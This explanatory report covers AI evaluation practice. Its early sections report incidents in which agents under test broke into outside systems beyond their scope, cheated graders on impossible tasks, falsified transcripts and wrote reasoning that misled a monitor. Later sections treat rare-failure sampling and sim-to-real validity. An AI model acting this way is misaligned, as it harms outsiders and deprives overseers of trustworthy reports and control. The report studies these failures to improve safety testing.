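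### Corrections and independent reviews

Anthropic's first count was too low. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff found runs that their search had missed, including a fourth incident from January 2026. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe.

METR's review of the OpenAI case is the most detailed independent account, but its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine earlier incidents or OpenAI's planned fixes. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says it marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The number of agents involved in the case is therefore better established than their motives.

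METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, but does not appear to have published the results. Its November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* AISI plans to have METR review AISI's own case.

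### False statements about the environment

Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. A model that believed this could reasonably assume that any system it reached was part of the exercise. Its attack might show that it was willing to harm outsiders, or only that it had drawn a sensible conclusion from bad information.

In July, Anthropic favoured the innocent explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its mind in September, after examining how Mythos 5 had handled the evidence. Fresh copies of the model, shown the results of its tool calls one at a time, judged 79% of those results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

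Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model settled on its harmful plan, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from taking the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

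These experiments make it less likely that the model made an innocent mistake, but they can't rule it out, because each replay began with a history of the model's own questionable choices and another model generated the later tool results. If the prompt had been accurate, Anthropic would have had much less need to work out what the model believed.

A sealed simulation protects real systems, but a model's behaviour in one may not show what it would do to a real target. Anthropic rebuilt the situation with a simulated internet, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The auditor model that ran the simulation was also trying to provoke misbehaviour. The results are reasonable evidence that the newer models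 are less reckless, but they don't show how often any of the models would knowingly attack a real target.

### Tasks without a legitimate solution

All three organisations had given agents tasks that the agents couldn't complete, or believed they couldn't. OpenAI's test developers hadn't realised that some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness couldn't be used to break into the target. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these tasks. At AISI, faulty prompts led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though others misbehaved even with correct instructions.

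In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside system.

An impossible task measures how an agent behaves when it can't succeed honestly, which is separate from hacking skill. Combining the two in one score can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks are impossible. One agent solves 60 of the other 90 and correctly reports that the 10 can't be done, while a second solves 55 and tricks the grader on all 10. The first scores 60% and the second 65%, so the less skilled agent ranks higher.

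### Checks before a run

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that cybersecurity tests have no outside connection by default, except to the tested model, and that evaluators verify this before every evaluation. It also recommends that the model first look for weaknesses in the test environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. This search should also run without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment.

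The evaluator can send a harmless request through each of the support agent's tools and confirm that nothing reaches the real payment service, courier or mailbox. Copied records need invented addresses, and fictional companies need names that no real company uses. Each run should also have its own copy of any shared service, which keeps agents from finding each other and protects the independence that sample-size formulas assume.

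The prompt should list the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic advises writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still makes sense if somebody has left a connection open, whereas the claim "You do not have internet access" would be false.

The instruction may need repeating during a long run, and the runs in the incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope immediately before Mythos 5's next step made it stop 90% of the time, but a reminder three turns earlier did so only 40% of the time. An instruction also cannot replace isolation, since OpenAI's agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

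Completing the task in a trial before the test shows only that it was solvable then, so the evaluator should also check that the target still works during the test. The agent also needs a working way to give up.

### Monitoring and stopping a run

AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. General security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the 28th, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had built a real-time monitor for the evaluation, though one could have caught the behaviour sooner. Anthropic has since introduced a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

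An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In another incident, though, the monitor worked only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both cases, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

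The stopping rule should cover both single runs and the whole evaluation. The support company could wait for a third wrongful refund before withdrawing its agent, because it bears the loss. But outsiders haven't agreed to the test, so if an agent tries even once to reach a system outside the test's scope, its run should end and the others should pause until somebody understands the cause.

The results should include runs that the monitor stopped. If 50 of 100 runs succeed, 30 fail and the monitor stops 20, the success rate without the monitor would have been between 50% and 70%. Leaving out the stopped runs gives 62.5%, which is correct only if they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That might not hold, because the most persistent agents may be both the most likely to succeed and the most likely to be stopped.

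### Reviewing the records

The evaluator should start from a complete list of runs and check network records as well as transcripts. Waiting for complaints is not enough, because neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed the break-in.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated, so testers should keep at least one record that the agent can't alter.

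If an agent reaches outsiders, the evaluator should tell them, preserve the evidence and find out why it happened. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests a narrower one could provide the basic facts first.

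### What each restriction costs in realism

| Restriction | What the test no longer shows | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No internet | How the agent performs with tools and information it could look up | Local copies of software and documents |
| Stand-in services | How it handles real delays and errors | Errors copied from the logs |
| Explicit scope | Whether it respects limits that nobody has stated | A separate sealed test without the statement |
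| Solvable tasks only | What it does when it can't succeed | A separate sealed set of impossible tasks, with an honest report as the right answer |
| Live blocking | What it would have done next | A sealed replay from the point where the monitor stopped it |

### Whether capability tests need the live internet

AISI argues for internet access in tests because a capable human attacker has it, so a test without it may understate what an attacker could do with the model. An underestimate can also hurt outsiders if a developer releases the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

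An evaluator can reduce the need for live internet access by supplying many of the tools and documents locally. Live access makes scores harder to interpret, because websites change between runs and an agent may find a published solution instead of working one out. It also lets the agent contact people who have not agreed to take part in the test.

Both organisations are restricting access more but have not banned it. AISI now requires a specific justification for access and is building finer controls over what agents can reach. Anthropic will consider access for unreleased models if the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

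That is a sensible default, and evaluators can also measure how much internet access affects scores. They could run the tasks in a sealed environment with local copies, then rerun a small subset under supervision with internet access that allows reading but not posting or uploading. If the scores barely differ, a live connection isn't worth the risk for that kind of task. Testing abilities that depend on other people's reactions, such as persuading a maintainer to accept code, would require volunteers who know they may be dealing with an AI agent.

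The support company has the easier option of connecting the agent to the live payment service but allowing refunds only to accounts the company owns, with a limit set in the payment service itself. The test will then include real delays and errors, and any wrongful refund will go to one of the company's own accounts.

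## Measuring rare failures with weighted samples

A sealed testbed lets an evaluator run as many fraud attempts against the support agent as the budget allows. But the owner still needs to know how often wrongful refunds happen with real customers. A random sample is slow to show this because almost every conversation in it will be fine. It is faster to pick more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and give each of them less weight in the result.

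### Dividing the cases between two groups

Suppose that 1% of the company's conversations are refund disputes, in which the customer contests the agent's first decision. The agent makes a wrongful refund in 0.8% of disputes and in 0.002% of all other conversations. In an average month, it makes 16 wrongful refunds in 2,000 disputes and four in the other 198,000 conversations. The total of 20 in 200,000 conversations is right at the owner's limit of 1 in 10,000.

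If the evaluator grades 10,000 conversations chosen at random, about 100 will be disputes. The expected number of failures is one, so the standard error of the estimated rate is about as large as the rate.

The alternative is a stratified sample. The evaluator sorts the log into groups, grades a random sample from each, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of real conversations. This works because the overall rate p is itself a weighted average:

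$$p = \sum_h W_h\, p_h \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\, \frac{k_h}{n_h}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\, \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

Here W_h is the share of real conversations that belong to group h, p_h is the group's true failure rate, and k_h is the number of failures among the n_h conversations that the evaluator graded. The estimate is right on average however the evaluator divides the graded conversations among the groups, but its standard error is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h√(p_h(1−p_h)). The evaluator has to guess each p_h in advance, perhaps from a pilot or an earlier version of the agent.

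| Sample of 10,000 | Disputes | Other conversations | Standard error, per 10,000 conversations | Random cases needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 100 | about 9,900 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| Best split | 1,675 | 8,325 | 0.53 | 35,300 |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.64 | 24,500 |
| Nearly all disputes | 9,900 | 100 | 4.43 | 510 |

The best split gives the same precision as about 3.5 times as many random cases. The gain is limited, even though one group fails 400 times as often as the rest, because the other conversations account for 83% of the variance under this split while producing only a fifth of the wrongful refunds. A sample of 8,325 of these other conversations has an 85% chance of containing no failures, and a single failure would more than double the estimate. If the sample contains none, the zero-failure bound for these conversations is still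 about 3.6 in 10,000, well above the owner's limit.

Knowing where failures can't happen helps much more. If the payment log shows no refunds outside the month's 10,000 refund requests, reviewers can skip the other 190,000 conversations and use the same 10,000 gradings to cover every request. They would then have an exact count of last month's wrongful refunds. If that count is about 20, the resulting estimate of the agent's underlying rate has a standard error of 0.22 per 10,000 conversations, less than half that of the best split. But many failures leave no such record. For example, a database doesn't show that the agent gave a customer bad advice about a warranty.

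### Giving each case its own weight

An evaluator can also give every conversation its own chance of selection, for example one that rises with the amount of money at stake. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) turns the failure rate in real use into an average over the test cases:

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[w(x)\,\ell(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

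The evaluator draws n cases from Q and averages their weighted losses. The factor w is the same kind of importance weight that corrected the results of Bing's advert experiments, applied here to the choice of test cases.

A stratified sample is a special case. Under the best split, each dispute has a weight of 0.01/0.1675, or 0.06, and each other conversation has a weight of 0.99/0.8325, or 1.19. An evaluator who left out the weights would report a failure rate of about 0.14%, nearly 14 times the true rate.

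Both estimates work only if every situation that can fail has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the chance is zero, failures in that situation never enter the average, and no weight can correct for their absence. If the chance is unknown, as when a reviewer picks conversations that look suspicious, nobody can calculate the weight. Reviewers could skip the 190,000 conversations without a payment only because those conversations couldn't contain a wrongful refund.

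The ideal Q would draw only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in real use. Every weight would then equal p, so a single case would be enough to find it. Building that Q requires already knowing which cases fail, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### Adversarial traffic for automated vehicles

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which *Nature* published in 2023, trained simulated traffic to be dangerous at the right moments. Most of the time, the cars around the test vehicle behave like those in recordings of real traffic. At selected moments, a neural network raises the chance that one of them will do something risky, such as cutting in. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios at each step:

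$$w = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here s_k is the position and speed of every vehicle at step k, u_k is what the surrounding cars do next, and P and q are the probabilities of that manoeuvre in natural and adversarial traffic. When the cars drive naturally, their ratio is 1. This keeps the weights from varying enormously between drives, as a product of hundreds of ratios far from 1 would.

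Training the network was difficult because most moments on the road contain no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the moments when no crash was close, which made up 99.78% of all steps in 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway.

On that highway, the test vehicle crashed in 0.32% of drives in adversarial traffic, compared with about 1 in 6.3 million in natural traffic, so the raw crash rate was about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, the rate of each type of crash agreed with the rate from 234 million natural drives, within the precision of the test. To estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, the test needed 190 million drives in natural traffic but an average of 91,000 in adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

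The saving is smaller than the increase in crashes because the weights were unequal. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,300 drives would have been enough.

The researchers then tested a real car, running open-source driving software, among virtual vehicles on two physical test tracks. They reached the same relative precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculate that natural traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests respectively. That is too many to run as a check, so the evidence that the weighted estimates are right comes from the simulations.

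### Rare answers to a single request

A language model's answers also vary by chance, so it may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. To measure such probabilities, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built an unsafe version of each model they tested. They weakened the model's tendency to refuse through activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it runs. They then collected answers from the unsafe version, had a judge model mark the harmful ones, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

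First they showed that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

The weighted estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues say that 500 weighted answers are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that failure rate, 500 ordinary answers would have a 5% chance of including at least one failure.

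This check is convincing for probabilities above roughly 1 in 10,000. For rarer failures, 10,000 ordinary answers are too few for a reliable comparison, and the researchers left out requests for which those answers contained no failure. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and the comparison does not show whether those are accurate.

The wording of a request can affect whether a model fails more than the randomness of its answers does. In one experiment, another model rewrote each request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence of how often a model will fail in use. To measure that rate,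 an evaluator has to average over a sample of the requests that people actually send.

The method also requires access to the weights, the numbers that define the model. If the support company rented its model from a developer that keeps the weights private, the developer could use the method but the company couldn't.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a sample

Weighting still requires some failures to appear in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures from a sample that may contain none. They estimated the probability that each request in the sample would produce the bad behaviour, which they called its elicitation probability, and looked at how quickly the highest probabilities rose as the sample grew.

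Their method converts each probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, the theory of extreme values allows only three shapes for the far end of a distribution. If the shape is the one called Gumbel, the share of requests that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln(\text{share above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the worst of n requests, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ.

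Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 refund requests. The top 1% have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a wrongful refund, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. Between these two levels, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On the straight line, it falls by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst of 100,000 requests would therefore have about a 2% chance of producing a wrongful refund, although no request in the sample came close to that.

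Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer, to save computing. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

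The forecasts are accurate enough to help decide whether a failure deserves more investigation, but not to show that the support agent meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. They also assume that future requests will come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when that distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

The methods can be combined because weighted answers provide the good estimates of small probabilities that extrapolation needs. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and report that the predictions matched reliably.

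### Finding errors and measuring accuracy in one test

Developers usually want to find failures to fix and to estimate how often the system fails. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tried to do both with 200 test cases. For each image classifier they tested, they had 10,000 unlabelled images to represent those it would process in use. Their program picks images one at a time, usually favouring those with signs of a likely mistake, such as low classifier confidence. It makes 20% of its picks at random, so that every remaining image has some chance of selection. A person labels each chosen image, and the final estimate corrects for the uneven selection.

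The researchers repeated the test 30 times on each of five combinations of classifier and dataset. One classifier of handwritten digits made 132 mistakes on its 10,000 images. Random samples of 200 images contained 2.8 of these mistakes on average, while those chosen by the confidence-guided version of the program contained 65.

But the confidence-guided version, which found the most mistakes, estimated accuracy less precisely than simple random sampling on all five combinations. Another version combined confidence with how unusual the image was compared with the training data. It found fewer mistakes, 24 for the same digit classifier, but its accuracy estimate for that classifier was about 17 times as precise as a random sample's, measured by squared error. It did better than random sampling on three combinations and worse on two, including the one with the least accurate classifier. That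 classifier got 30% of its images wrong, so even a random sample contains plenty of failures.

An evaluator should therefore decide which goal matters more before choosing how to select cases. The number of failures found does not show how good the estimate is.

### A few huge weights

Importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that it can also give infinite variance. This variance comes from cases that matter in real use but that the test rarely selects.

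In the sample with 9,900 disputes and only 100 other conversations, for example, each of those 100 has a weight of 99. In 99.8% of such tests, none of the 100 fails and the estimate is about 0.8 per 10,000. The calculated standard error is then only 0.09, because it reflects only the failures in the sample, all of which are disputes. A typical 95% interval would run from 0.62 to 0.98 and just exclude the true rate. In the other 0.2% of tests, a failure among the 100 pushes the estimate to about 100 per 10,000, which makes the estimates right on average even though nearly every one is misleading.

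Feng and colleagues saw a similar problem. One way of training the adversarial traffic produced more and more crashes, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends drawing some cases from the real distribution. If a share α of the draws comes from P, then Q(x) is at least αP(x), and no weight can exceed 1/α. If half of the conversations are drawn at random from all traffic, for example, no weight can exceed 2. Angell and colleagues mix the original model into the unsafe one for the same reason, but at each word or part of a word. The limits on these ratios multiply, so a long answer can still have a very large weight.

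An evaluator should also report how many failures came from each group and how much of the estimate depends on the largest weight. If most of the estimate comes from one case, the interval around the estimate is not very reliable.

### A wrong usage distribution

Weights can only correct a sample to the usage distribution the evaluator assumed. If disputes rise from 1% to 2% of conversations, the agent's rate of wrongful refunds will rise from 1.0 to 1.8 per 10,000, and grading more of last month's disputes won't reveal the increase. The evaluator has to keep counting disputes, which takes less work than grading them. A random sample of 10,000 conversations is enough to estimate the share of disputes to within about 0.2 percentage points.

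Mistakes in sorting are less serious. Suppose a program that labels disputes misses one in five and puts those with the other conversations. The estimate is still right on average, as long as the evaluator uses the program's labels both to draw the samples and to calculate the groups' shares. But it is less precise, because the best split now matches the precision of a random sample only 2.2 times as large, instead of 3.5 times.

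Some methods replace the usage distribution with an artificial one. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers to prompts that a program assembles from random numbers. At each stage, their method keeps the prompts with the most extreme results, varies them, and applies a stricter threshold. The probability of the final event is the product of the shares of prompts that pass each stage, so three stages that each keep a tenth reach events with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations and needs no access to a model's internals. But the results depended heavily on how the program assembled the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are controlled measures for comparing models and don't estimate how often these failures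 happen in deployment.

### Failures outside the sampled range

The adversarial traffic that Feng and colleagues trained can cut in or brake suddenly, but it can't produce fog or a faded lane marking. They cite a scheme that describes driving conditions in six layers, and their tests mainly cover two of them, road layout and moving vehicles. A car that handles traffic well but fails in heavy rain would get a good result, and the confidence interval would not reflect this weakness.

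The same could happen to the support agent if the company draws its sample only from English conversations. Evaluators have to search for such gaps by other means, including designed tasks and monitoring after release.

### Why an attack success rate is not a failure rate in use

Suppose a red team, a group of people who try to make a system fail, reports that 30% of its fraud scripts got a refund from the support agent. Nobody can weight these results to get the failure rate in real use, because nobody knows how likely a real customer is to send each script.

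The figure also depends on the team's effort. If a script works one time in 100, a team that runs it up to 100 times has a 63% chance of recording a success. Jones and colleagues point out that a search for the most effective prompts can find failures too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss failures that do occur in practice by focusing on the wrong prompts.

Williams and colleagues faced this problem when they compared their deployment simulation with OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. To forecast failure rates from those prompts, they had to fit a line relating earlier models' results on them to their real failure rates. A company releasing its first agent has no data from earlier models, and a new model may not follow the old pattern.

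Red-team results can still help plan a weighted sample. If a forged email from the courier fools the agent, the evaluator can search the log for conversations that contain courier emails, treat them as a separate group, and grade many of them. The evaluator can then get the group's share of real use from the log and its failure rate from the grades. If a month's 200,000 conversations contain no forged courier email, such attempts probably occur fewer than about three times a month, at least until fraudsters learn that the trick works.

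## Checking whether test results predict real use

Weights correct the mix of cases in a test, but not the differences between a test case and the real situation it stands for. A simulated customer may explain a problem more clearly than a real one, and an agent may behave differently if it works out that the customer is fake. Predictive validity is the extent to which test results predict results in real use. The direct way to measure it is to compare the two:

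1. Collect several systems, or several versions of one system, that have both test results and field results, meaning results from real use.
2. Before looking at the field results, decide which failure to count, in which unit, over which period and with which grader.
3. Compare the rankings, then the levels.
4. If they disagree, remove the differences between the test and real use one at a time to find which one causes the error.
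5. Repeat the comparison when the system or its use changes.

The best field results come from versions that ran at the same time, with customers randomly assigned to each. If the support company used one version in November and the next in December, the difference between their results would include the effect of the holidays.

### Rankings and levels

Suppose the company has field results for four versions of its agent and wants to check two tests against them. The table gives invented failure rates.

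| Version | Real use | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| B | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| C | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| D | 5% | 15% | 4% |

Test 1 ranks the versions correctly but triples every failure rate. This would happen if the agent failed only in refund disputes and disputes were three times as common in the test as in real use. Test 2 gets every failure rate right to within one percentage point, but it wrongly ranks B ahead of A and D ahead of C.

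Researchers usually summarise such comparisons with a correlation. If sᵢ is the test result of system i and fᵢ is its field result, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(f_i-\bar{f})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i-\bar{f})^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the systems' ranks. Both are 1 for Test 1 and 0.6 for Test 2. Tripling every test result doesn't change r, so a high correlation is no evidence that the levels are right.

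Test 1 is the better guide for choosing a version. But if the company required a failure rate below 5%, it would reject all four versions based on Test 1, although three of them meet the requirement in real use. The company could correct for this by dividing future Test 1 failure rates by three, as long as the next version fails in the same kinds of conversation.

Noisy field results make a good test look worse than it is. If the company graded only 500 real conversations per version, chance would reduce the correlation for a perfect test from 1 to about 0.8. With 3,460 conversations per version, the correlation would be about 0.96.

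### Robots in simulated and real rooms

Roboticists can copy a real room into a simulator and run the same software in both. Kadian, Truong and colleagues did this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) with nine navigation models, which steer a wheeled robot to a given point. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three ways, scanned each arrangement, and ran 405 trials in the room and 405 in the simulator. The real trials took about 40 hours.

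The simulator initially used the settings from a 2019 research competition. Almost all the models succeeded nearly every time in the simulator, while their success rates in the room varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, but it was 0.60 for a score that also penalises unnecessarily long routes. An evaluator who chose between these measures after seeing the results could make the same simulator look useless or fairly good.

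Much of the error came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the models had learned to use this as a shortcut, whereas the real robot stopped. Kadian and colleagues tried turning the sliding off and adding different amounts of random error to the simulated robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score. On the route score, the simulator now put five of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order, down from nine. The simulated scores also moved closer to the real ones. In the published scores, which run from 0 to 1, the average error for a model fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

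Adding random error to the simulator made its predictions worse, even though real robots never move exactly as instructed. The added errors probably didn't match those of this robot. A change that makes a simulator look more realistic can therefore make it less useful for prediction.

The improved correlations are somewhat optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine models and the same room for which they reported results. The sample is also small. With nine models, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97. A fairer check would use new models in another room.

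*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot arm. The researchers tested five models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. They changed the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled. The simulators' average rank correlations with the real results were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70, but the correlations varied widely with the type of change. One simulator ranked all five models correctly when the wording changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the appearance changed. With only five models, a random ranking would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so no single ranking is strong evidence.

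REALM, the simulator with the highest average correlation, was also the only one in which the four changes hurt performance in roughly the same pattern as in reality, with unfamiliar objects hurting it most. Training the models briefly on examples from REALM raised its average correlation to 0.875, but more training made the pattern of failures less realistic than it was with no training on those examples. The researchers also replaced a banana in one simulated task with five other foods. This changed the success rates but not the ranking of the models, as in Test 1.

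Other recent studies report closer agreement for particular tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) gives a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated results and 752 real attempts to pick up objects, but has less real data on opening and closing things. *X2Real* (2026) compares one model's simulated and real results across tasks and reports correlations of 0.96 for general manipulation and 0.74 for all tasks. These correlations show how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard for this model, but not how well it predicts which of two models is better. When the task was to put a spoon into a bowl, the model succeeded in 80% of simulated attempts and 100% of real ones, but in different ways.

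### Medical advice with and without people

A test that leaves out the user can give badly misleading results for a system that people have to talk to. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each participant read a description of symptoms, imagined having them, and decided what kind of care to seek and which conditions might be relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

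| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing care and significantly worse at naming conditions. In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. When they didn't, it was often because people hadn't told them enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. When a model did suggest a correct condition, people often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right, and people's final lists were only slightly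 more accurate.

Scores on standard exam questions didn't predict these failures. The researchers gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, about the same medical conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the scenarios correctly.

Simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o, were closer to people on average, but their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. When a scenario's score was 10 points higher in simulation, the score for people using GPT-4o was only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated scores had no relationship to people's scores.

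The participants were acting, so the results with people also come from a test rather than real use. Someone with real chest pain may describe it better than a participant reading about it, or may panic and describe it worse. The three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. The study is strong evidence that results for a model alone can't substitute for results with users, but weaker evidence about how well patients do with current models.

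Simulated users may predict results with real people better when the task is simpler. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and rarely complained about mistakes, which generally made the agent look better than it did with people. With tasks grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rate differed by about 8 points between one group of people and another, about 10 points between people and customers played by GPT-4o, and about 22 points between people and customers played by a model trained for human-like behaviour.

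GPT-4o might therefore be good enough to estimate how often the support agent handles refunds correctly. It would be a poor way to measure customer satisfaction, because simulated customers consistently gave higher ratings than people did.

### When two tests agree

Two tests can agree without predicting real use. Sheahan and Carroll compared their ranking of models on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with a published ranking from Petri, in which a model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. This agreement is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats, while Petri tests for serious misconduct such as deception and resistance to oversight.

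Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. WildChat may pick up a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what models do in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary failures, such as inventing facts or misjudging when to refuse. In that case, neither ranking provides much information about the serious misconduct. They don't know which explanation is right. To investigate, an evaluator could remove the ordinary failures from Petri's scores and rank the models again. If the agreement disappeared, the second explanation would be more likely.

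The agreement may also be partly due to the choice of models. Newer models score higher on both tests, and any two tests with that pattern will agree fairly well on a list that mixes old and new models.

Sheahan and Carroll's comparison with real use gave weaker results. For each of 18 kinds of failure, they ranked OpenAI models by how often it occurred on WildChat, and again by how often it occurred in ChatGPT. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. That is high enough to help a developer decide what to investigate, but too low to help choose between two similar models.

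A test can correctly predict each change and still rank models in the wrong order, as figures from Williams and colleagues show. The table compares how often four models produced hateful content on OpenAI's set of difficult prompts and in real use.

| Model | Difficult prompts | Real use, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
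| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

At each release, results on the difficult prompts correctly predicted whether hateful content would become more or less common. But across all four models, the rank correlation between those results and the rates in real use is zero. GPT-5.4 did about twice as well as GPT-5 on the difficult prompts but produced hateful content 3.4 times as often in real use. This may be partly because the models served users at different times, so the rates in real use also reflect changes in what people asked.

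For most of the models, the failure rates on these prompts are hundreds of times too high to predict real use. This is expected, since OpenAI chose prompts that had caused trouble before. Forecasting the real rate requires test cases closer to real traffic, such as replayed conversations, which predicted failure rates to within a factor of 1.5 in the median case.

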